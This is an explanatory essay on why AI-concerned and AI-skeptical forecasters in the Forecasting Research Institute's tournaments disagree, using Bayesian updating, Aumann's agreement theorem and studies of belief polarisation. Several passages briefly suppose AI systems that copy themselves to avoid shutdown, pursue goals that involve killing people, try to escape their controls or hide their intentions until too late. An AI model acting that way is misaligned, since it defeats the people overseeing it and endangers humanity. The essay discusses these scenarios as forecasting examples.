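# Can disagreement about AI facts alone explain the split between AI-concerned and AI-skeptical forecasters?

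## Who are the AI-concerned and AI-skeptical forecasters, and how far apart are they?

Forecasters disagree widely about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy humanity this century. Some put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2100 at one in five or more, while others put it near one in a thousand. Much of the systematic evidence on this split comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to elicit better forecasts and make them useful to decision-makers. The economist Ezra Karger runs the institute with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock.

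AI-concerned forecasters assign a substantial probability to AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while AI-skeptical forecasters assign a very low one. When the Institute brought the two groups together in 2023, it expected the concerned participants to put the probability of extinction above 10% and the skeptical participants to put it below 1%. The labels refer only to a forecaster's probability, so an AI researcher can be a skeptic and a generalist can be concerned.

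"Skeptic" is a somewhat misleading word for the second camp, because people who give very low estimates of AI risk do not treat it as negligible. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.38% chance that AI kills nearly everyone comes to about 30 million expected deaths. In surveys around the Institute's 2022 tournament, generalist forecasters with very low estimates of AI risk were asked to divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, and they gave AI the largest share of both. They put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when they divided a hypothetical $50 billion from scratch, in the survey after the tournament. The skeptics of 2023 also gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad AI outcomes over the next thousand years, as Karger explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think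 about existential risks*.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants forecast and debated 59 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and other long-run threats. About half were superforecasters and half were experts.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The term comes from an earlier contest run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers to answer the agency's questions. Each year, the project named the top 2% of them superforecasters and put them on teams together, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Their record covers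 events at most a couple of years away, and it is unknown whether their skill extends to forecasts about 2100. On the tournament's own short-range questions, superforecasters have so far done about as well as the experts, based on the 38 outcomes covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 studied biological risks, 12 nuclear weapons, 9 climate, and 15 long-run threats in general. To recruit them, the organisers approached university departments, company laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Analysts then sorted the applicants by publications and work history. A "domain expert" is an expert answering questions in their own field, so the expert medians for AI come from the AI specialists.

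In the year before they took part, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has AI among its main concerns, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, one of the more concerned superforecasters, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he had met only a fraction of the participants. His account is quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Even with that limitation, the expert median should not be taken as the opinion of the AI research profession.

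Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members argued again and revised their forecasts. Most participants put in dozens of hours, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

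Paying people for accurate long-range forecasts was difficult, because nobody could collect a prize after human extinction and most participants will not live to see questions about 2100 resolved. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had proposed a partial remedy called reciprocal scoring, which also scores people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments. The tournament used this method for questions beyond 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and earned money for accurately guessing what the experts and the superforecasters would answer. The tournament also paid for accurate forecasts of nearer events and for written arguments that persuaded others.

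### What the two groups predicted

The tournament asked about two levels of disaster. A *catastrophe* kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and *extinction* leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. Astral Codex Ten points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, which each killed around a fifth of humanity, might not have counted as catastrophes because they took decades.

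The table gives each group's median forecast for events by 2100, with half the group above that figure and half below. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in percentage points | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
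| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 11 | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5 | 6 |

The all-causes figures appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the 2023 summary of the tournament's main report. According to that summary, the groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, in percentage points.

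How the gaps between the two groups compare depends heavily on the measure. In percentage points, the gap on extinction from AI is more than five times the gap on extinction from nuclear weapons. As ratios, the two gaps are nearly equal, at 7.9 and 7.4. Two probabilities near zero can't be many points apart, even when forecasters disagree strongly. A patient who thought an operation killed 0.38% of patients may well call it off if she learns that it kills 3%, because that makes it about eight times as deadly. Hardly anyone would care about the same change in points if it moved a football team's chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%.

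The better measure depends on the purpose. The difference in percentage points matters to an official who allocates money by expected deaths, because expected deaths are the probability times the number of lives at stake. The ratio is a better guide to how much evidence two people would need to reach agreement, because evidence multiplies odds.

*Odds* compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not. A 20% probability of rain is odds of 1 to 4, or one wet day for every four dry ones. For rare events, odds and probabilities are almost the same number (a probability of 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999). The format of a question can greatly change the answer. When the Institute surveyed the general public about extinction, people who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%, while those who answered in the form "1 in so many" gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The two versions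 also included different example probabilities, which may account for some of the difference.

Nobody knows how much this problem affected the tournament. An Institute employee, replying in a personal capacity to readers of the 2023 summary, guessed, plausibly, that it affected participants less than the public, since most experts already had settled views and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most of what researchers know about eliciting forecasts comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The figures in the table are therefore better evidence of a difference between the groups than of the size of the risk.

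The groups differed much less on questions with a clear historical record. They gave similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed more about unprecedented events, including those involving AI. Forecasts of such events depend heavily on the *prior*, the probability a person gives a claim before considering a given piece of evidence. When a smoke alarm goes off while someone is making toast, most people don't run into the street, because their prior for a house fire was very low and the alarm hasn't raised the probability far enough. Both groups could base their priors for natural pandemics on centuries of records, but no such records exist for machines more capable than people, so two careful forecasters can have very different priors.

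Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth on this measure had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole. However, these scores are not a reliable guide to which group to trust. Superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small circle who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, and that familiarity could explain their higher scores without any special insight into the year 2100.

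### If advanced AI arrives

Both the superforecasters and the experts in the tournament thought it likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do what people can do, would exist by 2100, though the experts were somewhat more confident. This suggests that the gap between the groups doesn't come only from superforecasters doubting that very capable AI would arrive.

A survey after the tournament asked for *conditional forecasts*, which give the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. It asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, and defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% for AI-caused extinction without the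 assumption. Among the AI experts, fewer than 25 of whom answered, the corresponding medians were 6% and 2%.

On this evidence, agreement that AGI is coming would leave most of the gap in place. The ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' falls from about nine to six, while the difference between them grows from under 2 percentage points to 5. A second version of the question defined the arrival of transformative AI by economic growth, as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Supposing that happened, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 1%, a ratio of only three. The difference between the two versions may be noise, because the expert sample is small and the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had, but it suggests that part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" would amount to once it arrived.

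### Few minds changed

The organisers had hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute judgment, and the two groups would move toward each other. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither group materially shifted the other in four months of discussion, despite payments for persuasion. This was true even of the most active participants.

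The stalemate of 2022 is, on its own, weak evidence that the disagreement would survive a better conversation, because the debate may have been too thin to change anyone's mind. McCluskey complained that the organisers had spread the discussion over far too many questions. He would have liked to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. He recalled one modest success, with a participant who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical treatment of causation, the participant came to think the problem might be solvable. Other participants described slow exchanges in written comment threads. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Fatigue probably contributed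 too, since experts and superforecasters met only after months of work.

The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in 2023 with 22 people who held more extreme views, 11 concerned and 11 skeptical. The concerned group's initial median forecast of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, compared with 0.10% for the skeptical group.

That study used its own definition of *existential catastrophe*, which Matthews (2024) set out in Vox. It covers extinction and also an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and left the rest to rebuild would meet the 2022 definition of a catastrophe but would fall far short of this one. The numbers from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable. Still, the camps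 are clearly far apart, by about 25 percentage points, or a factor of 250.

Both groups are informed and have heard each other out, so a gap this large needs explaining. They may disagree about AI itself, for example about how capable it will become, whether it will pursue goals its makers did not intend, and whether people could stop it. But participants in 2022 who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which would be odd if the two groups disagreed only about AI.

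## What is the argument that AI facts alone cannot explain the split?

The argument comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the Forecasting Research Institute's report on the 2023 study. It takes up only a few sentences in a chapter on what the researchers call worldview disagreements, which are differences that extend beyond AI, such as how far to trust a long chain of theoretical reasoning.

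The researchers noticed that each side cared much more about changes of mind among people like themselves. Concerned participants expected to become far less worried if several leading alignment researchers, who study how to make AI do what its makers intend, halved their estimates of the risk. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the same question expected no change in their own views. One of them said of these researchers, "They seem to think very differently to me."

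From this lack of trust, Rosenberg and colleagues infer that the disagreement extends beyond AI-related facts. If the two sides differed only about such facts, they argue, people would change their minds on learning a new one. In steps, the argument runs:

1. People who disagree only about AI facts will change their minds when they learn a new AI fact.
2. The participants discussed AI for eight weeks and barely changed their minds.
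3. Therefore, the participants disagree about more than AI facts.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if the participants also learned a new AI fact during those eight weeks. Otherwise, a new fact might still resolve their disagreement, just as a confession might quickly bring a jury to agreement after a week of deadlocked discussion.

In his Vox article on the study, Matthews supplies the missing premise. He argued that if unequal access to information caused the split, people's beliefs would have moved more when the project exposed them to a great deal of new information and contrary opinion. This is a good argument against ignorance as the explanation. By the end, both sides could summarise their opponents' case well, which Rosenberg and colleagues treat as part of the evidence that the sides understood each other. They call that evidence "moderate" in the body of the report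 and "strong" in its conclusion. But nobody in 2023 could know what AI will do in 2060, so two people with all the information available then could still disagree about it.

### What it means to disagree only about facts

Suppose two friends are planning a picnic for Saturday. Both think rain would ruin it and that it would otherwise go well, but one thinks rain is much more likely. They disagree only about the weather, so they will agree about the picnic once they see what the weather is on Saturday. If one of them instead enjoyed picnics in the rain, they could agree that it will rain and still disagree about whether the picnic will go well.

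The same distinction can be made exact for AI. Let U be an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and let C be some development in AI that may or may not happen first. P(U) is the probability a person gives to the catastrophe. P(U|C) and P(U|not C) are that person's conditional forecasts of it, with C and without C. Anyone whose forecasts are consistent must satisfy this equation:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

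Two people have a purely factual disagreement about C if they differ only in P(C), the probability they assign to C happening. They share both conditional forecasts, meaning they agree about what to expect for humanity if C happens and if C doesn't happen.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. In their example, C is a burst of "transformative" economic growth caused by AI before 2030.

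| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative growth, P(C) | 1% | 44% |
| Chance of catastrophe with it, P(U\|C) | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of catastrophe without it, P(U\|not C) | about 0.1% | about 0.7% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe, P(U) | 1% | 40% |

Alice's overall forecast is 1% × 90% plus 99% × 0.1%, which comes to 1%. Bob's is 44% × 90% plus 56% × 0.7%, or 40%. They look as far apart as many real pairs in the 2023 study, but almost all of their disagreement is about whether the economic growth will happen by 2030. If it does, Alice's forecast rises from 1% to 90%, the same as Bob's. If it doesn't, Bob's falls from 40% to 0.7%, and Alice's falls to 0.1%.

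The example is not quite a pure case, because Alice and Bob also give different forecasts without growth. The gap is trivial in percentage points, but one forecast is seven times the other, which is close to the ratio between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from AI in the 2022 tournament. If Alice and Bob had both said 0.1%, Bob's overall forecast would have been 39.7%, and learning whether growth occurred would have ended their disagreement entirely.

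When two people share both conditional forecasts, the gap between them equals the difference in their P(C) multiplied by the difference between P(U|C) and P(U|not C). For Alice and Bob, that is 43 points times roughly 0.9, or about 39 points. A development therefore explains a large gap only if the two people disagree strongly about whether it will happen and agree that it matters a great deal. Many facts about AI have little effect on a person's forecast. In an example published with the study's data, the Forecasting Research Institute describes a forecaster called Eve, who gives a 3% chance to catastrophe and a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people before 2030. Her forecast of catastrophe would be 3% with or without the attack. The first premise of the argument therefore has to mean a *relevant* new fact, since people can learn other facts without changing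 their minds.

The equation also limits which developments could account for the real split. P(U) is a weighted average of the two conditional forecasts, so it must lie between them. If a skeptic at 0.1% and a concerned forecaster at 25% gave the same two conditional forecasts, both would have to put the chance of catastrophe at no more than 0.1% without C and at least 25% with it. None of the developments in the 2023 study came near this, since the median skeptic's forecast never rose above 1.5% on the assumption that one of them had happened. A combination of developments might come closer, but the researchers did not ask participants to suppose several at once.

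Real disagreements usually have more than one source. In another of the report's imaginary pairs, the worried forecaster gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving and the unworried one gives it 1%. Both put the chance of catastrophe at 60% if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, the worried forecaster still puts the chance at 60%, while the other puts it at 0.4%. They would therefore agree completely if AGI arrived, but would be slightly further apart than they are today if it didn't. Part of their disagreement is about whether AGI is coming, and the rest is about how dangerous the world would be without it.

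For the real participants, P(U|not C) is less certain than the other three quantities. The researchers asked for P(U), P(C) and P(U|C), then calculated P(U|not C) from the equation. Participants never said directly what they would think if a development failed to happen, so any carelessness in their three answers affects the calculated value. The researchers dropped thirteen observations, 2% of the total, because the forecasts were logically incoherent.

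### What counts as an AI fact?

The strength of the conclusion depends on what counts as an "AI-related fact", which the report's glossary doesn't define. The narrowest reading covers events that people can observe by 2030, such as an evaluator finding that an AI model can copy itself and avoid being shut down. On this reading, the conclusion is that the two sides would still disagree even if they knew what would happen in the next few years. That is a modest claim, because seventy years would remain before 2100. Similarly, two doctors may disagree only about a thirty-year-old smoker's lungs, and next year's X-ray still probably won't settle whether he will die of lung disease.

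A broader reading of "AI facts" includes any event in AI's future, however distant, except the catastrophe itself. If the catastrophe counted, agreeing on the AI facts would mean agreeing on whether it happens, and the argument's conclusion would be false by definition. The question is then whether the two sides would agree about the risk if they expected the same developments. Rosenberg and colleagues say the sign of a deeper disagreement would be that the two sides agree about most AI developments but still disagree about the risk. Their participants don't fit that description well. Both sides expected powerful AI this century, but they disagreed sharply about much of what would follow. For example, the concerned group's median probability of a year of explosive economic growth by 2070 was 43%, and the skeptics' was 2%.

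An AI fact can also be a general truth that isn't tied to a date. The two groups argued at length over whether highly capable AI systems tend to acquire goals whose pursuit would kill people. Concerned participants thought this very likely. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less human interference, so systems with quite different goals would come into conflict with people. This hypothesis is called instrumental convergence. They also worried that a system trained to pursue a safe goal might pursue a dangerous one in unfamiliar conditions. Skeptics accepted that such goals were possible but saw no compelling reason to think them much more likely than others. They argued that most possible goals don't require anyone's death, that violence and deception have serious drawbacks, and that a system trained on human data would probably pick up human values.

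A factual disagreement of this kind can look like something else. Suppose two people both give powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, close to what each group said in 2023, and agree that catastrophe has a 50% chance of following if such systems tend to acquire deadly goals and no chance if they don't. If one person gives that tendency a probability of 56%, they will put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. If the other gives it 0.2%, they will put the chance of catastrophe at about 0.1%. They reproduce the entire gap between the groups while disagreeing about only one fact about AI. But a researcher who asked them only about the arrival of powerful AI would find that they agreed on P(C) and were far apart on P(U|C), and might conclude that their real disagreement lay outside AI.

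Those figures are invented, and at least one real skeptic was less extreme about goals, putting the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%. No skeptic in the study initially put the chance of the catastrophe above 3%, so this one must also have doubted other steps, such as whether a superintelligent AI would arrive by 2100 or could kill everyone if it tried.

If general truths count as AI facts, the conclusion becomes the very strong claim that the two sides would still disagree about the catastrophe even if they agreed on how AI systems acquire goals, how controllable they are and everything else there is to know about the technology. The 2023 study could not show this, because its participants did not agree on those matters, which would have been hard to settle. One skeptic quoted a researcher's remark that most fields can check a theory by observation or mathematics,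 but that neither can be used for AI risk.

People may also disagree about AI facts for reasons that have nothing in particular to do with AI. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments, for example, will probably give little weight to instrumental convergence, and so will give a lower estimate than the concerned group of how often AI acquires dangerous goals. When Rosenberg and colleagues write that the disagreements reach beyond AI-related facts, they may mean that the two sides also disagree about other subjects, or that something other than AI knowledge leads them to different views of AI. Their examples fit the second claim better, because they concern the kinds of evidence each side finds reliable. That claim is also easier to defend, because it could be true even if the two sides disagreed only about AI facts.

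### Did the participants learn a new fact?

Rosenberg and colleagues give the main reason to doubt the missing premise. Just before drawing their inference, they write that participants "did not get very much new evidence about what will happen with AI" from talking and reading comments online.

The skeptics read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's series of essays arguing for taking advanced AI seriously. Most of them also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (which funded the study) and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, participants had a call with someone from the other side. These activities supplied arguments and opinions, which can change a forecast if they draw attention to something the forecaster has overlooked. But every skeptic had already taken part in the 2022 tournament, where participants debated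 the same risk for months, so the skeptics had probably overlooked less.

When the study was running, GPT-4 had just become available, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three concerned participants lowered their forecasts, one from 60% to 30%, because people were taking the risk more seriously or regulation looked more likely. This is the behavior expected of people who disagree about facts, so these cases support the first premise but weaken the case for the conclusion.

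Even with better evidence, most skeptics might have stayed about where they were. A consistent forecaster's present estimate equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore cannot expect more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. For the same reason, they cannot expect more than a 0.4% chance of rising to 25%. A skeptic who learns something relevant will usually learn that things are going roughly as expected. A concerned forecaster at 25%, by contrast, could consistently expect as much as a 75% chance of ending up near zero. The concerned forecasters' failure to move further is therefore better evidence of a deep disagreement than the skeptics' failure to do so.

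The argument is stronger if the new fact is what the other side believes. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% should care that careful, well-informed people put it at 25%, unless they distrust how those people reached the figure. A judgment about whose reasoning to trust is not an AI fact in any ordinary sense, so on this reading the participants' indifference to one another's views points to something beyond AI. The evidence is still weak, because the skeptics knew before the study began that many experts were more worried than they were. Skeptics who had already taken those opinions into account had no reason to change their forecasts on hearing them again. At least one skeptic did respond, doubling a very low forecast after seeing that most people had given higher ones.

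The lack of movement counts against the idea that the sides disagree merely because they haven't heard each other's arguments. But showing that they disagree about more than AI facts requires evidence that doesn't depend on what became known in April and May of 2023. Conditional forecasts can provide some, because a forecaster who supposes that a development has happened treats it as a known fact without having to wait for it. If the two groups still gave very different forecasts after supposing the same development, their disagreement could not be only about whether it will happen.

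This test has a weakness, because two people can read the same question and imagine different events. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. A concerned forecaster may picture a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may picture an incident that barely meets the wording of the question. Their conditional forecasts would then be far apart, even if both would react the same way to any actual event. The argument's first premise is also open to question, since people with different priors can accept the same new fact, revise their forecasts correctly and remain far apart.

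## Can rational people learn the same facts and still disagree?

Two people can learn the same fact, agree completely about what it means, and end up no closer together. This follows from *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a colleague comes in with a wet umbrella, and this is 20 times as likely on a rainy day as on a dry one. Someone who had given rain odds of 1 to 4 should now give it odds of 20 to 4, or a probability of 83%.

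Suppose two forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% and 20%, about where the two groups of 2023 finished. Their odds are 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, which are 208 times apart. Both then learn something that they consider ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if one isn't. Each multiplies their odds by ten, so the skeptic rises to 1.2% and the concerned forecaster to 71%. If they had instead considered the news ten times less likely given a coming catastrophe, they would have fallen to 0.012% and 2.4%. Their odds stay 208 times apart in both cases, but the gap between their probabilities grows from about 20 percentage points to 70 in the first case and shrinks to about 2 in the second.

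The table shows what happens as more facts of the alarming kind arrive.

| Tenfold facts learned | Skeptic | Concerned forecaster | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 96.2% | 85 |
| 3 | 54.6% | 99.6% | 45 |
| 4 | 92.3% | 99.96% | 8 |

Four such facts would bring this pair close to agreement, though someone who checked after two might conclude that evidence was driving them apart. The facts have to be independent, meaning that even once the others are known, each is still ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Three newspapers that print the same agency report, for example, supply only one piece of evidence.

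Weaker evidence can make a skeptic look stubborn. A fact that is only 1.2 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't would raise the concerned forecaster's estimate from 20% to 23%. It would raise the skeptic's from 0.12% to 0.14%, which looks like no change, even though both forecasters have multiplied their odds by 1.2.

Even a strong fact may do little to show which forecaster made the better forecast. Suppose the tenfold fact has a 50% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The skeptic gives it about a 5% chance of turning up, and the concerned forecaster gives it a 14% chance. If it turns up, it favors the concerned forecaster's view over the skeptic's by a factor of less than three.

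### When disagreement should end

The skeptic and the concerned forecaster stay 208 times apart because they started that far apart. If they had started with the same prior, just hearing each other's opinions should bring them together. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same priors, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have quite different information. *Common knowledge* is a demanding condition because it requires that both people know the two probabilities, that each knows the other knows them, that each knows the other knows this, and so on without end.

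The theorem works because a rational person's opinion is evidence. In Aumann's illustration, two people start with no idea how a coin is weighted, and each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two-thirds. The other sees tails and puts it at one-third. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to one-half.

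A person's opinion usually doesn't reveal everything they know. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) considers two people who take turns stating only their probabilities. If they have common priors and each could have learned only finitely many things, they always reach agreement, but it can take time.

An example that Aumann gives in abstract form can be played with four cards, numbered 1 to 4. A dealer draws the 1 and asks Maria and Tom for the probability that the card is a 1 or a 4. The dealer tells Maria whether the card is in the low pair or the high pair, and tells Tom only whether it is the 4. Both know these rules. The conversation then goes like this:

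1. Maria, who knows the card is a 1 or a 2, says one-half. Tom learns nothing, because she would have said the same about the high pair.
2. Tom, who knows only that the card isn't the 4, says one-third. Both now know that both of them have ruled out the 4.
3. Maria says one-half again. If she had been holding the high pair, she would now know that the card was the 3, and would have said zero.
4. Tom therefore rules out the 3, and says one-half too.

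An eavesdropper would hear Maria repeat herself and Tom give in for no apparent reason. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such a deadlock can last for any number of rounds before it suddenly breaks. Forty years later, their *Rational Dialogues* (2023) showed more generally that almost any finite exchange of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, however strange it sounds. The one exception is an exchange in which someone claims complete certainty and the other person doesn't immediately agree.

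So eight weeks of people repeating themselves can't prove that any of them was irrational, or even that they started from different priors. But this is a weak defence of a long deadlock, because the examples have to be carefully constructed. According to the 1982 paper, two people with common priors will almost always reach the opinion they would have reached by sharing all their information, and will do so in a single step. When well-informed people still disagree after months, it is much more likely that one of the theorem's conditions has failed.

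Trust is one of those conditions. Aumann notes that stating opinions aloud makes them common knowledge only if the two people trust each other, and many of the 2023 participants doubted the other side's way of thinking. Aumann was also unsure whether people have common priors. People who respect each other often disagree strongly about probabilities. He thought this might be evidence that their priors differ, but said they might instead suspect each other of systematic biases in handling evidence.

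In 1962, the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different priors watch the same sequence of events, their forecasts of what comes next will eventually become and remain nearly the same. The main condition is that they "agree on what events are possible" (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996, *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*). A forecaster who put the chance of catastrophe at exactly zero could never raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. In *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, Parmigiani (2012) summarizes the result by saying that rational people who aren't too opinionated will agree once they share enough data.

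In the table above, one forecaster's odds remain 208 times the other's, but after enough evidence both probabilities are so near 100% that the difference hardly matters. Enough evidence against catastrophe would similarly bring both probabilities close to 0%.

The theorem doesn't specify how long agreement takes, and for AI it could take a very long time. If the risk were spread evenly over 75 years, a forecaster who put it at 20% would expect any one year to pass without a catastrophe with 99.7% probability, and a forecaster who put it at 0.12% would expect the same with 99.998% probability. A year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence for either view. The forecasters could agree sooner only by watching for earlier signs of danger, and they would have to agree on what those signs mean.

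### When the same evidence means different things

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) showed in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that even slight doubts about what evidence means can prevent agreement. Suppose Ines and Paul want to know whether a hill contains gold, and they share the results of thousands of tests on its rock. Ines is almost sure that each test is right 70% of the time, while Paul is almost sure that the figure is 72%. Each allows a tiny chance that the tests are uninformative.

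In the end, 70% of the tests point to gold, and Ines concludes that the hill contains gold. Paul expected 72% if there was gold and 28% if there wasn't. With thousands of results, he can't put the difference down to luck, so he decides that the tests are worthless and goes back to his prior. If one of them started at a one-third chance of gold and the other at two-thirds, they will end up at least a third apart, however many more tests they run. Before the testing began, each was nearly certain that they would learn the truth and the other wouldn't.

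Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss how more of the same evidence can weaken a case. Inspectors who found radioactive residue at three sites in a country would probably conclude that it had a secret weapons program. If they found residue at every site they visited, they would start to suspect their instruments.

Tiny doubts don't always prevent agreement. Their effect depends on the exact shape of people's beliefs about the accuracy of the evidence, and some common shapes allow agreement. When the doubts are small, people also come close to agreeing for long periods before they drift apart again. The AI forecasters have never had such a period. They have also had few shared observations, and far larger doubts than Ines and Paul about what those observations mean.

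The same report can even move two rational people in opposite directions. Suppose a developer announces that one of its AI systems tried to escape its controls and that staff stopped it. Two forecasters agree on the probability of hearing such a report in each of three situations:

- 20% if no catastrophe is coming
- 60% if a catastrophe is coming and dangerous AI gives itself away early
- 10% if a catastrophe is coming and dangerous AI hides its intentions until it is too late to stop

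The two forecasters disagree only about how a dangerous AI would behave. The concerned forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that it would give itself away. The skeptic puts that chance at 10%, reasoning that a machine able to destroy humanity would be too clever to get caught.

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the report if a catastrophe is coming | 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55% | 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 10% = 15% |
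| Chance of the report if none is coming | 20% | 20% |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Forecast before the report | 20% | 0.12% |
| Forecast after the report | 41% | 0.09% |

Neither of them has made a mistake or ignored the news. One takes the report as a warning and the other as a reassurance because they answer another question differently, and that question is also about AI.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when the same evidence can move two rational people's beliefs in opposite directions. If the evidence depends only on the disputed claim, and both people agree on how it depends on that claim, their beliefs must move in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if something else also affects the evidence and the two people disagree about it. For example, two people who glance at an unfinished chess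 game may agree that white is winning but draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger, because they disagree about who is playing white.

To see how often such cases arise, Jern and colleagues filled in their models with random probabilities. Two people who disagreed at the start moved further apart in 5% to 12% of trials, depending on the model. Rational polarization is therefore uncommon in these models, but it doesn't require finely tuned probabilities.

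### Distrusting the source

Someone who distrusts the source of a report can accept that the report exists and still learn little from it. Suppose a reliable expert would have a 90% chance of giving a warning if a catastrophe were coming and a 9% chance otherwise, making the warning ten times as likely if a catastrophe were coming. If the skeptic, who puts the risk at 0.12%, trusted the expert completely, the warning would raise her estimate to 1.2%. If she instead thought there was a 90% chance that the expert would give the warning whatever the facts were, the warning would be only about 1.09 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming, and her estimate would rise to 0.13%.

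Distrust can also polarize people. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in what they already believed, and many psychologists took this as proof of bias.

Jern and colleagues show that unbiased people could have reacted the same way. In their model, a supporter of the death penalty thinks there is an 80% chance that it deters crime and an 80% chance that most experts think it doesn't. An opponent holds the reverse of both opinions. Both agree that a study reaches the right answer 90% of the time if the expert consensus is correct, and 50% of the time if the consensus is wrong.

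The supporter thinks the consensus is probably wrong, so a study may well come out either way, and one study on each side is about what she would expect. If the death penalty didn't deter crime, the consensus would probably be right, and the studies would probably have agreed. The mixed results therefore raise her probability that the death penalty deters crime from 80% to 88%. By the same reasoning, the opponent's probability falls from 20% to 12%. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment's results can't rule out that people reasoned like this.

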